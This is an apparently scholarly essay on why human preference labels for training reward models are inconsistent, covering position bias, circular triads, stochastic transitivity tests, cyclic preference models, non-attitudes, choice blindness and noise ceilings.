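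In Dsouza and Kovatchev's full data, agreement across formats is no weaker than agreement within a format, although they say it is weaker. One person's answers matched across formats on 60% of pairs, while two people's answers matched on 59% when both made comparisons and 54% when both gave ratings. For comparisons, agreement within the format is higher than agreement across formats (67% against 62%) only after they remove the pairs on which two annotators differed most, a step that by design raises agreement between annotators.

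Asking people to rate responses and choose between them in one sitting hides the difference between the two formats. Wang and colleagues' annotators rated both responses and then immediately chose between them. The strength of their preference correlated at 0.90 with the difference in helpfulness ratings. Dsouza and Kovatchev separated the two tasks and found a correlation of 0.55. Averaging similar answers raises the 0.90 figure, but carry-over from rating to choosing probably does too, since someone who has just rated one response 4 and the other 3 is unlikely to choose the one rated 3.

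Removing the tie option can also make indifference look like preference. Wang and colleagues did this to encourage close reading. On 45.5% of pairs with equal helpfulness ratings, the combined choices still favored one response, and they take this as evidence that comparisons pick up finer distinctions than ratings do. Chance could produce much of it. If nobody sees a difference and each annotator calls one response "slightly better" at random, three annotators all pick the same one 25% of the time. With four annotators, at least three agree 62.5% of the time, and with five, three always do. Keeping the three most similar answers therefore creates a winner on many pairs where nobody has a preference. (Language models used as judges also pick winners between responses that they score almost equally, as Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, found.)

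### What balancing the order fixes

Researchers balance the order of the two responses by randomizing it or by showing every pair in both orders. If two models are equally good and people pick the first response 55% of the time, a model that always comes first will win 55% of comparisons. With a balanced order, each model wins half.

When one model is better, balancing the order still identifies the right winner but shrinks its lead. Suppose order alone decides 40% of a judge's choices, the median share that *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) reported for language models choosing between texts. If the judge prefers model X's responses in 70% of the pairs decided by content, X wins 62% of balanced comparisons (out of 100 pairs, 42 decided by content and 20 decided by order).

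Even when the order is balanced, the more likely label for a pair can depend on which response comes first. If a person picks A with probability 0.6 when it is first and 0.3 when it is second, the more likely label is A in one order and B in the other. Asking them ten more times in the same order would only make the researcher more certain of the label that order favors. Averaging the two orders gives A a probability of 0.45, a slight lean towards B that can't be seen from a single label.

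A stricter method is to ask in both orders and record a tie whenever the answer changes, as Bansal and colleagues did when GPT-3.5-Turbo was the judge. For the person with probabilities of 0.8 and 0.6, this would label 48% of pairs A, 8% B and 44% ties. Excluding ties, 86% of the labels would match the person's overall lean, but the person leans towards A on the tied pairs too.

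## When a person's choices form a circle

Reversals and position effects each involve a single pair of responses. With three responses, a person can choose A over B, B over C, and C over A, and no ranking fits all three choices. If this cycle comes from wavering, it will probably disappear when the person judges the pairs again. If it is stable, no score that gives each response one number can reproduce the person's choices.

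### Counting circular triads

A person's choices are transitive if, whenever they choose A over B and B over C, they also choose A over C. Because people waver, psychologists also define transitivity for choice probabilities. Let P(A, B) be the probability that a person picks A over B. Weak stochastic transitivity requires that

if P(A, B) ≥ 0.5 and P(B, C) ≥ 0.5, then P(A, C) ≥ 0.5.

Strong stochastic transitivity requires P(A, C) to be at least as large as the larger of P(A, B) and P(B, C). The usual reward model formula satisfies both conditions, because the score difference between A and C is the sum of the differences between A and B and between B and C.

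When a person has judged each pair only once, researchers can count circular triads, meaning sets of three responses whose choices form a cycle. Kendall and Babington Smith built a coefficient of consistency on this count in 1940, which Singh and Davidov, in *Modeling cyclicality and intransitivity in paired comparisons data*, list among the earliest tools of its kind. Suppose a person compares every pair among n responses, and response i wins wᵢ of its comparisons. Every triad that isn't circular contains exactly one response that beats the other two, so adding up wᵢ(wᵢ − 1)/2 over all responses counts those triads. The rest are circular:

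d = n(n − 1)(n − 2)/6 − Σ wᵢ(wᵢ − 1)/2.

The coefficient is 1 − d/d_max, where d is the number of circular triads and d_max is the largest number possible. For n items, d_max is (n³ − n)/24 when n is odd and (n³ − 4n)/24 when n is even. The coefficient is 1 when the choices form a perfect ranking.

If five responses win 4, 2, 2, 1 and 1 comparisons, two of the ten triads are circular. The maximum is five, so the coefficient is 1 − 2/5 = 0.6. That is only slightly better than the average of 0.5 for a judge who flips coins, since a quarter of that judge's triads would be circular on average.

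### Cycles that come from wavering

Someone who follows the ranking A, B, C with probability 0.8 in every pairing makes a cycle 16% of the time. A and C are furthest apart, so the person may pick A over C more often, say with probability 0.9. The two possible cycles then have probabilities of 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.064 and 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.036, so 10% of triads are still circular even though the person has no circular preference.

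Repeating each pair helps to distinguish random error from a stable cycle. If this person judges each pair three times and the researcher keeps the majority choice, the share of circular triads falls from 10% to about 3.3%. With five judgments per pair, it falls to about 1.1%. A stable cycle would instead become clearer with more repeats. But a person who sees no difference between the responses and has to pick one will still produce majority cycles a quarter of the time, whether the researcher collects three judgments per pair or 21. A tie option would remove many of these cycles.

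### The dispute over real cycles

The best-known evidence for stable cycles in individuals comes from *Intransitivity of Preferences* (Tversky, 1969). Tversky used five gambles, ranging from a 7-in-24 chance of $5.00 to an 11-in-24 chance of $4.00. He showed each chance of winning as a black sector on a disc, without numbers, so neighboring gambles looked about equally likely to pay out. He expected some people to ignore these small differences and choose the larger prize, but to choose the safer gamble when comparing the two extremes, where the difference in chances would be obvious.

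Eighteen Harvard students took part in a preliminary session, and Tversky kept the eight who showed this pattern. They judged every pair 20 times over five weekly sessions, with other gambles mixed in to make earlier choices harder to remember. Six of the eight violated weak stochastic transitivity, five of them significantly by Tversky's test. One student chose the first gamble over the third 70% of the time, the third over the fifth 60% of the time, and the fifth over the first 85% of the time. Another student described almost exactly the rule Tversky had in mind but didn't think it would lead to intransitive choices.

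Tversky's second experiment is closer to judging responses, because the options had several qualities. Students chose between college applicants described by their intellectual ability, emotional stability and social facility. He again screened the students, keeping 15 of 36, and built sets of applicants around the smallest difference in ability that seemed to matter to each student. With three judgments per pair, 30.7% of triads violated weak stochastic transitivity, compared with the 19.9% he would have expected from wavering alone.

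*Transitivity of Preferences* (Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober, 2011) argues that violations of weak stochastic transitivity don't show that anyone had a circular preference. Its example is an academic who always picks the nearest of three meeting places, but teaches on Mondays, Wednesdays and Fridays, in a different building each day. Her rankings on the three days are ABC, BCA and CAB. Over a term, she picks A over B two thirds of the time, and likewise B over C and C over A. These choices violate weak stochastic transitivity, though she has a strict ranking every day.

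They propose a test that allows rankings to change. In any ranking, at most two of the statements "A over B", "B over C" and "C over A" are true. However often a person moves between rankings, it follows that

P(A, B) + P(B, C) + P(C, A) ≤ 2.

The academic's choices add up to exactly 2. For the student with the 70%, 60% and 85% choices, the sum is 2.15, but with 20 judgments per pair its standard error is about 0.17, so chance could easily explain the excess. Six of Tversky's eight students exceeded the limit on at least one triad, but only one did so significantly, and another was borderline (p = 0.05). A 1985 reanalysis by Iverson and Falmagne, which Regenwetter and colleagues cite, also found that only one of Tversky's violations of his original criterion, weak stochastic transitivity, was significant.

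Regenwetter and colleagues then ran their own version with 18 students, without screening them. Each student judged every pair 20 times in each of three sets of five gambles: an updated version of Tversky's, a set with equal expected values, and a set with prizes such as movie rentals and paperbacks. One student significantly exceeded the limit in both cash sets and nobody did in the third, which makes two violations in 54 tests, about as many as chance would produce.

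Circular triads were still common. Across all 18 students, 10.9% of triads were circular for the updated gambles, 11.5% for the equal-value gambles and 2.7% for the other prizes. In one set, a student made 55 of 200 triads circular, slightly more than the 50 expected from coin flips, but the test found no significant violation. The student who failed the test made only 29 circular triads with the updated gambles. The number of circular triads is therefore a poor guide to whether a person's underlying preference is circular.

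However, someone who has a stable circular preference but follows it only 65% of the time on each pair passes the test, because their sum is 1.95. The test can only detect cycles that a person follows more than two thirds of the time on average, and with 20 judgments per pair it will miss many that are only slightly stronger. Regenwetter and colleagues estimate that it detects 76.6% of violations, but they drew the simulated violations at random from all the possible ones, so this figure doesn't measure how well the test detects weak cycles.

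How quickly people move between rankings also matters. Birnbaum (2011) points out in *Testing Mixture Models of Transitive Preference* that the test assumes a person draws a ranking afresh for every choice. A third of the academic's triads would be circular if she did that, but none would be if she kept one ranking while judging all three pairs. Grouping choices that a person made close together could therefore distinguish changing rankings from a circular preference, even though both give the same overall proportions.

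Later evidence hasn't settled the question. Ranyard and Taylor, in *Intransitivity and transitivity of preferences*, report that many individual data sets from six replications of Tversky's gambles violated weak stochastic transitivity in predictable ways. Changing rankings could explain some of these violations, but it is less clear why changing rankings would so often produce the cycle that Tversky's rule predicts.

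A few people probably have stable cycles when the options are built to produce them. Tversky said that his experiments didn't address how often this happens with ordinary options. *Testing Transitivity* explains that researchers usually start from a theory that predicts a cycle and choose options to fit it. Nobody designs model responses this way, so even a firm result for gambles would be little evidence of how common stable cycles are among responses.

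### How several qualities could make a stable cycle

Suppose a person compares responses on accuracy, brevity and tone, and picks whichever is better on two of the three. Someone asks how to get red wine out of a carpet and receives these responses:

| Response | Accuracy | Length | Tone |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | No errors | 300 words | Neutral |
| B | One small error | 80 words | Curt |
| C | Two small errors | 150 words | Warm |

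Suppose a person compares AI responses two at a time on accuracy, tone and brevity, and picks the one that is better on at least two of the three. Response A beats B on accuracy and tone, B beats C on accuracy and brevity, and C beats A on brevity and tone. The person's choices form a circle, and they will make the same three choices next week. Makhijani and Ugander (2018) use this majority rule, with some noise added, to model intransitive choice in *Social Choice Random Utility Models of Intransitive Pairwise Comparisons*.

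The cycle arises because the rule ignores the size of each difference. If the person gave each response points for accuracy, brevity and tone and added them up, the totals would form a ranking. More generally, a person might compare options one quality at a time, turn each difference into an advantage or disadvantage, and add these up. Tversky proved that with three or more qualities, such choices are certain to be transitive only if every advantage is proportional to the difference in value. If a gap of two errors always counts for more than twice as much as a gap of one, for example, some set of responses can produce a cycle.

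Tversky's rule for gambles is an extreme case in which small differences have no effect on the choice. Similarly, a person might choose the more accurate of two responses if the gap in accuracy is large, and the shorter one otherwise. If each of three responses is much shorter than the last but has slightly more errors, this person prefers the shorter response in each neighboring pair. But they prefer the longest response to the shortest, because the two small gaps in accuracy add up to a large one.

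Whether people judge responses this way depends partly on how the responses are presented. Tversky expected people to compare options quality by quality when a display presents one quality at a time, and to evaluate each option as a whole when it presents one option at a time. Reading one response and then the other seems closer to the second case, which should make cycles less likely. A form that asks people to compare accuracy, then brevity, then tone before making an overall choice could make them more likely.

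Researchers would need the same person to judge all three pairs in a triad several times to find stable cycles in judgments of model responses. The three-day retest in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* couldn't reveal any, because participants saw only two responses to each request. The rankings that Ouyang and colleagues collected can't contain cycles. Collecting 20 judgments per pair, as in the gambling experiments, would be difficult, since people recognize a paragraph they have read before much more easily than a slightly different gamble.

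### Cycles in other kinds of data

Other reports of cyclic preferences concern choices pooled from several people. If three people rank the responses ABC, BCA and CAB, a majority prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, even though each person is consistent. This is the Condorcet paradox, and it can affect any dataset that pools labels from several people. Regenwetter and colleagues applied their test to 107 pooled data sets, and only four significantly exceeded the limit that a mixture of rankings allows. Majority cycles can occur within that limit, so this result is compatible with the paradox.

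Language models also produce cycles when they act as judges. In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) had seven open-weight models compare every pair of 50 items in each of four tasks. The models judged which joke was funnier, which person a runaway car should hit, which city had more people, and which isotope had the longer half-life. The researchers varied the wording and showed each pair in both orders. In nearly every case, they could reject the hypothesis that a model followed a single ranking with random noise.

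They rejected it because the models violated strong stochastic transitivity, which can happen without a cycle. For example, a model violates it by picking A over B and B over C 90% of the time, but A over C only 60% of the time. Some of the violations were cycles, including one about which of three people to sacrifice. Chawla and colleagues suggest that a model switches between several rankings, much like the academic with three classrooms. But in eight of the 28 combinations of model and task, their fitted mixture contained essentially one ranking, so something else must explain the violations there. These results also don't show whether a human judge's choices would form the same cycles.

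In some datasets, researchers build the cycles themselves. *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) started from UltraFeedback, a dataset in which an AI system rated responses on instruction following, honesty, truthfulness and helpfulness. The researchers looked for triads in which A was rated higher than B on one quality, B higher than C on another, and C higher than A on one of the qualities. They then labeled each pair by the quality that completed the cycle. The paper calls these labels human preferences, but neither a person nor the AI system made these choices. The triads show that responses have different strengths, as the carpet example requires, but they don't show that anyone's overall preferences form a cycle.

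### What a cycle costs a single score

To match all three choices in a cycle, a score R would need R(A) > R(B), R(B) > R(C) and R(C) > R(A), which would make R(A) greater than itself. A ranking can match at most two of the three choices, so the highest accuracy possible on a circular triad is two thirds.

The loss over a whole dataset is much smaller unless cycles are common. If a person compares every pair in a set of responses and a share c of the triads is circular, no score can match more than 1 − c/3 of the choices. This is because any score gets at least one pair wrong in each circular triad, and each pair belongs to the same number of triads. With 10% circular triads, the limit is 96.7%. The limit also counts cycles the person created by accident, though there is no reason for a score to match those.

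A reward model trained in the usual way may not match even two thirds of a person's preferences in a cycle. Suppose a person chooses response A over B, B over C, and C over A, each 80% of the time. The three score differences around the cycle always add up to zero, and the recorded choices are most probable when all three scores are equal. The model then predicts 50% for every pair, although the person has a clear preference in each.

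Zhang and colleagues found results in this range on their four constructed datasets, where a standard reward model got 50.0%, 61.6%, 62.4% and 62.9% of choices right. They liken such models to random guessing. If the test covered complete triads, however, no single score could have exceeded 66.7%, so three of the four results would be close to the maximum.

A weaker cyclic tendency affects the strength of preferences without changing their order. Following an example in Singh and Davidov, suppose a person prefers A to B by 2 points, B to C by 2 points, and A to C by only 1 point. These choices are transitive, so a score can match all of them, but it can't match their strengths because A's lead over C would have to be 4 points. The model will predict the winners correctly but not how often the person picks them.

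### Models that permit cycles

To represent a cycle, a model has to give each response more than one number. The General Preference Model of Zhang and colleagues gives each response a list of numbers and combines the lists of two responses to predict the choice. In the simplest version, a response has two coordinates, (x, y), and the log-odds of choosing response 1 over response 2 are

x₁y₂ − y₁x₂.

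Swapping the responses reverses the sign of this quantity, so the prediction doesn't depend on which comes first. If the coordinates are points on a circle of radius 1, the quantity is the sine of the angle from the first point to the second. Three responses spaced 120 degrees apart each beat the next with probability 0.70, and the last beats the first. With longer lists, the model scored 100% on all four constructed datasets, though the tests used different pairs from the same data it had trained on.

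This flexibility makes it harder to say which response is best. In the two-coordinate version, a response beats only those within the next half-turn of the circle. Three evenly spaced responses never all fit inside a half-turn, so no fourth response can beat all of them. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves that longer lists of coordinates reduce this problem but don't remove it. For any fixed length, the model can't represent a response that beats every member of some cycle. The paper's own model adds an ordinary score to the cyclic part, so a response with a high enough score can beat the whole cycle.

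Models that permit cycles can also be harder to fit. With the usual formula, the likelihood of the recorded choices has a single peak as the scores vary, so a program that keeps improving the scores will find the best ones. Makhijani and Ugander prove that allowing cycles removes the property that guarantees this (a concave log-likelihood), so a program may stop at a worse solution. This matters less for reward models built on large neural networks, where training has no such guarantee even with a single score.

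Better results on ordinary tests don't show that people have cyclic preferences. Zhang and colleagues report that their model raised the average score on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, from 74.85% to 82.29% with a small language model and from 90.56% to 91.90% with a larger one. RewardBench asks models to tell a better response from a worse one, so its items contain no cycles, and the extra numbers must have helped in some other way.

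Models that permit cycles could also do harm when the training data contain only one choice per pair. The person with choice probabilities of 0.8, 0.8 and 0.9 produces a cycle in one triad out of ten, and such a model can learn these accidental cycles as if they were preferences. A single score per response can't fit them, which is an advantage if most cycles come from wavering.

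## Why the same person answers differently

Two labels aren't enough to explain why a person chose response A on Monday and B on Thursday. The person may prefer A and have chosen B by mistake, in which case collecting more labels will show the preference. If they have no preference, the additional labels will be random too.

Economists face the same problem when someone offered the same gambles twice chooses differently. *Learning to Maximize (Expected) Utility* (Dohmen and Gerasimou, 2024) lists five standard explanations, including random error, limited attention and deliberate randomization. It investigates two more: people may see the options as equally good, or may still be learning what they want.

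### A settled preference with random error

The simplest account is that a person has a stable preference, but something irrelevant, such as a skimmed sentence, occasionally reverses their choice. The usual reward model formula fits this account. Small disturbances can reverse a choice only when the responses are close in quality, so reversals should be common on close pairs and rare when one response is clearly better. Reversals should also be unrelated to wording and order, and over many repeats the person should choose their favorite most often.

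Choices about money fit the first prediction. *The Physics of Preference* (Maksymov and Pogrebna, 2023) reports five experiments in which people chose between a lottery and a series of sure payments, making every choice four times. In one experiment, the lottery was an 80% chance of £40 and the payments ran from £16 to £36. Most participants chose the lottery over small payments and the cash over large ones, but were inconsistent when the payments were in between. Depending on the lottery, 73% to 98% of participants had a range of payments for which their choices were inconsistent.

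Judgments of model responses may follow the same pattern. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*'s three-day retest, people repeated their strong preferences more often than their slight ones, though the gap could be chance. But they failed to repeat about a quarter of the strong ones, which this account doesn't easily explain. If a response really seemed much better, skimming a sentence shouldn't change the choice that often. Either the errors are large, or people say "much better" about weak preferences.

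### No preference, or one made on the spot

A non-attitude is an answer given by someone who has no preference on the matter. The idea goes back to Philip Converse, who, as Ghafouri and colleagues recount, found in a 1964 study of public opinion that people's answers to some political questions correlated so weakly over time that many seemed to be answering at random. People answer anyway to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant. Paid labelers have another reason, since they can't finish the task without clicking something.

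When the order is randomized, a person with no preference between two responses should repeat their choice about half the time, and asking them more times won't produce a favorite. But if the order stays the same, a habit of choosing by position can make them look perfectly consistent. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) describes an experiment by Nisbett and Wilson in which people chose among four identical pairs of stockings. They picked the rightmost pair almost four times as often as the leftmost, and nobody mentioned position as a reason.

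A person forms a constructed preference while answering, from whatever considerations come to mind at the time. Unlike someone with a non-attitude, this person has reasons, but the reasons depend on the occasion. In the classic example, people compare a safe bet with a small prize and a risky bet with a large one. Many choose the safe bet but then name a higher selling price for the risky one, perhaps because naming a price draws their attention to the prize. A rater who has just caught a false claim might likewise give accuracy more weight when judging the next pair of responses.

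If people construct their preferences as they answer, their answers should shift in predictable directions with the wording, the format and the preceding items, and stay the same when these are fixed. Random error around a settled preference would produce neither pattern. In practice, the two explanations are hard to tell apart because a person's attention also shifts for reasons researchers don't record. If those shifts are haphazard, both explanations can produce the same choice probability, such as a 0.7 chance of picking one response over another.

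### Responses a person can't rank

Suppose someone asks for help with a eulogy and gets a funny draft and a solemn one. They may find neither better and still deny that the two are equally good. Philosophers test for this by slightly improving one option. If the drafts were equally good, fixing a clumsy sentence in the funny one should make the person prefer it. If they still can't choose, the drafts weren't equal. Decision theorists call such preferences incomplete.

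A forced choice hides whether a person finds two options equally good or can't rank them, because people may well pick arbitrarily in both cases. *Constructive Decision Theory* (2009) traces the difficulty of telling these cases apart to Savage's work in 1954. *Indecision Modeling* (2020) adds that people hesitate when neither option is good enough or when both are attractive. A rater comparing two wrong answers might click "about the same" only because there is no "both are bad" button.

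Dohmen and Gerasimou quote Luce and Raiffa (1957), who suspected that circular choices often arise when people have to choose between options they can't compare. Costa-Gomes, Cueva and colleagues (2022), in *Choice, deferral, and consistency*, tested a related idea with real goods. One group had to choose, while the other could pay a small cost to defer. When people in the second group did choose, they were generally more consistent. This would happen if people deferred when they couldn't rank the options, but it would also happen if they deferred choices that were hard for some other reason, since leaving out hard choices raises consistency.

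### Careless reading and real changes of mind

People sometimes reverse a judgment by mistake. They skim, click the wrong button or misread the scale, especially when the form is confusing. Careless annotators should make mistakes even on items with an obvious answer, so Qiu and colleagues included pairs of identical responses among those that their eight annotators rated for similarity. The annotators gave these pairs the maximum score in 46 of 48 ratings and never scored them below 4 out of 5. Yet they changed a third of their overall ratings on repeated pairs.

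Inattention therefore doesn't easily explain those changes, but it can't be ruled out, because comparing two different texts takes more effort than noticing that two are identical. *Consistency is Key* acknowledges that inattention may explain some of the inconsistency in its two-week retest, even though the researchers screened their crowd workers in advance.

People can also change their minds for good reasons, such as learning that a claim in the response they preferred is false. A real change should happen once and persist, so six judgments of the same two responses might be A, A, A, B, B, B. Random errors would be scattered through the sequence.

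Dohmen and Gerasimou found signs of a more gradual change. They had 308 people in the UK and Germany make the same 15 choices among gambles five times, with no feedback. By the last round, 57.5% made choices that fitted a strict ranking of the gambles, nearly twice the share in the first round, and people were deciding faster. Memory alone can't explain this, because people who repeated inconsistent early answers would have stayed inconsistent. Some of the early inconsistency apparently came from people who were still working out what they wanted or how to do the task. If raters of model responses learn in the same way, their later judgments deserve more trust than their earlier ones.

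### Sorting 44 inconsistent ratings

Ghafouri and colleagues divide labels into four categories and recommend a treatment for each. They would exclude non-attitudes or give them less weight, and interpret constructed preferences cautiously while improving the question. For measurement artifacts, such as ratings from people who misunderstood the task, they would fix the form or screen the raters. They would train models on genuine preferences, which include real attitudes that haven't yet settled.

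The scheme was applied to the 44 cases in PRISM where one person's scores for the same reply to the same message differed by at least 15 points.

| Type of message | Cases | Non-attitude | Constructed | Artifact | Genuine but unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generic, such as a greeting | 18 | 18 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Factual | 8 | 7 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Subjective | 10 | 0 | 6 | 4 | 0 |
| Value-laden | 4 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
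| Request for a piece of work | 4 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| All | 44 | 25 | 14 | 4 | 1 |

One person rated the same neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model twice, giving it 87 and 54. Ghafouri and colleagues call this a constructed preference, because a reader could see the answer as balanced or evasive. Another person gave 47 and 1 to a reply that only repeated the user's message, a difference the researchers call an artifact. The only genuine but unsettled preference came from a person who gave 63 and 85 to a model's agreement with a political opinion.

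The researchers treat the close link between message type and category as support for their scheme, but they assigned the categories partly by reading the messages. They reasoned that nobody could have a real preference about a greeting, so an inconsistent score for a greeting had to be a non-attitude. The link in the table mostly reflects that reasoning. They acknowledge that they can't observe what people were thinking, and that an extreme non-attitude and a very unstable constructed preference could produce the same scores.

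The scores barely separate the categories. The average gap was 36.5 points for non-attitudes and 33.1 for constructed preferences. The paper calls 63 and 85 moderate scores, but under its own coding rules a score of 80 or above is extreme. By those rules, the political case and the Kanye case have the same pattern, with one extreme score and one in the middle.

The paper classifies 57% of the 44 cases as non-attitudes. That figure is not an estimate for PRISM as a whole, because the cases include only inconsistent ratings. It is also a poor estimate for inconsistent ratings, because each case had to involve the same reply word for word. A model is far more likely to repeat itself after "Hello" than after a request for a story, so the sample overrepresents greetings, and with them non-attitudes.

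### Rewording a request

The paper's second test uses PluriHarms, in which 100 people rated, from 0 to 100, how harmful it would be to answer various requests. Ghafouri and colleagues found three pairs of requests that they considered to differ only in wording. In 47 of 281 comparisons (16.7%), a person's two ratings were more than 30 points apart.

| Subject of the two requests | People | Average ratings | More than 30 points apart |
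|---|---|---|---|
| Overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems | 91 | 79.6 and 64.7 | 24.2% |
| Finding weaknesses in an app | 90 | 48.2 and 49.3 | 22.2% |
| Education of Goldman Sachs executives | 100 | 6.2 and 6.2 | 5.0% |

They interpret the large gaps as constructed preferences, formed in reaction to surface wording. The reactor pair is the best evidence for this, because the average fell by 14.9 points from one wording to the other, and random error wouldn't push people in one direction. But the two requests may not be equivalent. The first asks how to raise reactivity rapidly while ignoring alarms, and the second asks how to maximize power output, which some readers may see as less reckless.

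In the app pair, the large gaps nearly cancel out, as we would expect from random error. These requests aren't clearly equivalent either. One includes the phrase "without exploiting them", and according to the paper, a stated protective purpose should lower a harm rating. A single researcher judged whether the requests were equivalent.

The test also lacks a baseline because nobody rated the same wording twice. Some or all of the large gaps in the app pair might have appeared without any rewording. A follow-up survey with 15 people and two reworded pairs found a significant shift for one pair (p = 0.025) but not for the other, which is too little evidence to establish whether rewording changes ratings.

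Four other pairs each included one request that was meant to be worse than the other. People rated the milder request more than 15 points higher in 31 of 392 comparisons (7.9%). The paper attributes these reversals to non-attitudes. One person gave 100 to a request for a description of children tormenting a cat and 6 to a more graphic version, though the paper acknowledges that confusion about the scale could explain this.

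These ratings suggest that wording can affect a judgment of harm, but nobody judged a response, so the ratings don't show how often wording changes which of two responses a person prefers.

### Whether a richer noise model is enough

A statistician could object that none of this requires a new theory of preferences. The usual formula can take extra terms, for example

P(A preferred to B) = σ(k[R(A) − R(B)] + b),

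where k is how closely a person's choices follow the scores on a given kind of item, and b is the pull towards response A when it comes first. Someone with no preference has k = 0, and someone who always picks the first response has a large b. If the scores also depend on wording and format, the formula covers constructed preferences too. The four categories then become different settings of one random-utility model, meaning a model in which people choose the option with the highest score after some random variation.

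Ghafouri and colleagues agree that such extensions exist but say the categories still need different treatment. A constructed preference is informative as long as the wording stays fixed, while a non-attitude contains no information about values under any wording. They also point out that less consistent raters in PluriHarms gave lower harm ratings, which symmetric noise around a shared score would not produce.

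The point about harm ratings is weak against a rich model, since a term for each rater's leniency would capture it. The point about treatment is stronger, but a fitted model could also guide treatment by giving little weight to labels with a low k. Both sides depend on repeated judgments, which researchers rarely collect. When each person judges a pair once and everyone shares the same scores, the model can estimate a person's k only from how often they agree with the others. A person with firm but unusual tastes then gets a low k, like a person with no preference, though repeated judgments would distinguish the two.

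### Choice blindness

Wu tested whether people notice when someone misreports their choice to them. Fifty crowd workers each compared 20 pairs of responses from a public dataset and explained some of their choices on a separate page, which showed only one response under the heading "You selected this response as the better one." On four trials per person, the page showed the response they had rejected. In 91.0% of these 200 trials (95% interval 86 to 94%), the participant wrote a justification without objecting. Psychologists call this failure choice blindness, a term from earlier experiments with photographs of faces.

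| What the justification referred to | Trials | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The swap itself | 18 | 9.0% |
| The response the person had really chosen | 69 | 34.5% |
| The swapped response | 42 | 21.0% |
| Nothing specific | 71 | 35.5% |

People clearly adopted the swapped response and praised its content in only 42 trials. In 69, they gave reasons that fitted their original choice, which suggests that they remembered what they had liked and perhaps didn't reread the page. Nine people who never objected during the task described the swaps in a questionnaire afterwards, so not objecting doesn't prove that someone missed the swap. Language models sorted the justifications into these groups and people checked the results, so the boundaries are approximate.

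Failing to notice a swap is different from choosing differently on a second comparison. Participants compared both responses and recorded a choice before the swap, so it didn't affect the label. To catch it, they had to remember one text and check it against another, with no second response on the screen. A participant could miss the swap by trusting the page even if they would choose A every time, or catch it by remembering the text even if they would choose A only half the time. The 91.0% therefore can't be converted into a reversal rate, and Wu lists retest stability as a question for future work.

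Wu argues that the result supports the view that people construct their preferences, and cites earlier studies in which a swap changed what people chose later. For instance, people who came to believe they had picked a certain face tended to favor it afterwards. A similar effect with model responses would be good evidence that the original preferences were weak, but Wu didn't ask participants to choose again. The experiment shows that a specific, fluent justification is poor evidence of a settled preference, since people wrote such justifications for responses they had rejected.

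### Self-agreement against between-rater agreement

The scheme in *Consistency is Key* for telling subjective items from ambiguous ones has four cells. The percentages show where its 200 items fell.

| | People disagree with each other | People agree with each other |
|---|---|---|
| People repeat their own labels | Subjective (14.5%) | Straightforward (40.0%) |
| People change their own labels | Ambiguous, difficult or badly labeled (36.5%) | Systematic errors or changed values (9.0%) |

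The bottom right cell is odd, because people normally disagree with each other at least as often as with themselves. Some items will land there by chance or because the two measures have different cut-offs. Otherwise, many people must have changed their minds in the same direction.

The experts' own explanations don't match these cells, but the two experts agreed with each other too little to be a reliable standard (kappa ranged from 0.02 for anaphora to 0.47 for entailment), so the mismatch doesn't refute the table. With only 16 people per item, each item's self-agreement rate also has a margin of error of about 21 points, enough to move many items into the wrong row.

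Even with better data, the table would separate only some of the explanations, because its bottom left cell could contain non-attitudes, constructed preferences, responses that people can't rank, and careless answers.

### Observations that separate the explanations

More repeats would help most in explaining why a person's answers differ. If a person judges a pair ten times, with gaps long enough to forget it, a change of mind should appear as one lasting switch. If the researcher also varies the order and wording, constructed preferences should change with them. Ten repeats are still few for a single pair. Someone who prefers A with probability 0.8 will pick it at least eight times out of ten in only 68% of series, and someone with no preference will favor one response by eight to two or more in 11%. Researchers would need to pool results from many pairs, and people would soon recognize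 the texts.

Confidence is a weaker clue. If people have settled preferences and make random errors, they should repeat their confident choices more often, but a constructed preference can feel just as certain while it lasts. Reversals between confident answers may be more useful. A person who calls A much better one day and B much better the next probably applied a different standard, learned something or misread the page, rather than making a small random error.

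Time on task can reveal carelessness when it is too short for someone to have read the responses, such as ten seconds for two 300-word responses. Otherwise, it is hard to interpret, because people may decide slowly when two responses are close or when they can't rank them. Participants in Dohmen and Gerasimou's experiment also became faster as they became more consistent.

Letting raters decline to choose separates cases that a forced choice combines, but only if they have different buttons for "Equally good", "I can't compare these" and "I have no opinion". Even then, careless raters may click whichever is quickest. *Reasons and Means to Model Preferences as Incomplete* (2018) describes a proposal by the economists Danan and Ziegelmeyer that discourages this by counting two options as incomparable only if a person will pay a small price to postpone the decision. The design in *Eliciting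 and Distinguishing Between Weak and Incomplete Preferences* (2021) lets people select several options from a menu, so they don't have to invent a favorite.

When Dohmen and Gerasimou let people defer a choice at a small cost, they did so infrequently, and mostly on the harder menus. About a quarter of participants were consistent across all 75 decisions once the analysis allowed for ties, and about half of these treated at least one pair of gambles as equally good. Ties therefore explained some apparent reversals, but a researcher who is free to call any reversal a tie can explain every reversal, as Davidson and Marschak warned in 1959. The small-improvement test guards against this by checking reported ties. When a rater calls two responses equal, the researcher can correct a clumsy sentence in one and show the pair again later. A rater who really saw them as equal should now tend to pick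 the corrected one.

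## How well any score could predict an inconsistent judge

A score always ranks the same response in a pair higher. If a person chooses response A on Monday and B on Thursday, the score can match only one of those two labels. The noise ceiling is the highest agreement any predictor could reach with a set of labels, given how inconsistent they are. This ceiling can be higher than people's self-agreement, sometimes by more than ten percentage points, so a model can match people better than they match themselves.

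### From self-agreement to a ceiling

Suppose a person picks response A with probability 0.8. A predictor that always guesses A will match 80% of their labels on average, and no other rule does better. The person's earlier answer matches a new one only 68% of the time, because the earlier answer is B one time in five.

For any pair, let q be the probability of the person's usual choice (the larger of p and 1 − p). The best possible accuracy on that pair is q, and self-agreement is q² + (1 − q)². Over many pairs, the ceiling C is the average of q, and overall self-agreement r is the average of q² + (1 − q)². Knowing r doesn't determine C, but it does confine it:

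r ≤ C ≤ (1 + √(2r − 1)) / 2.

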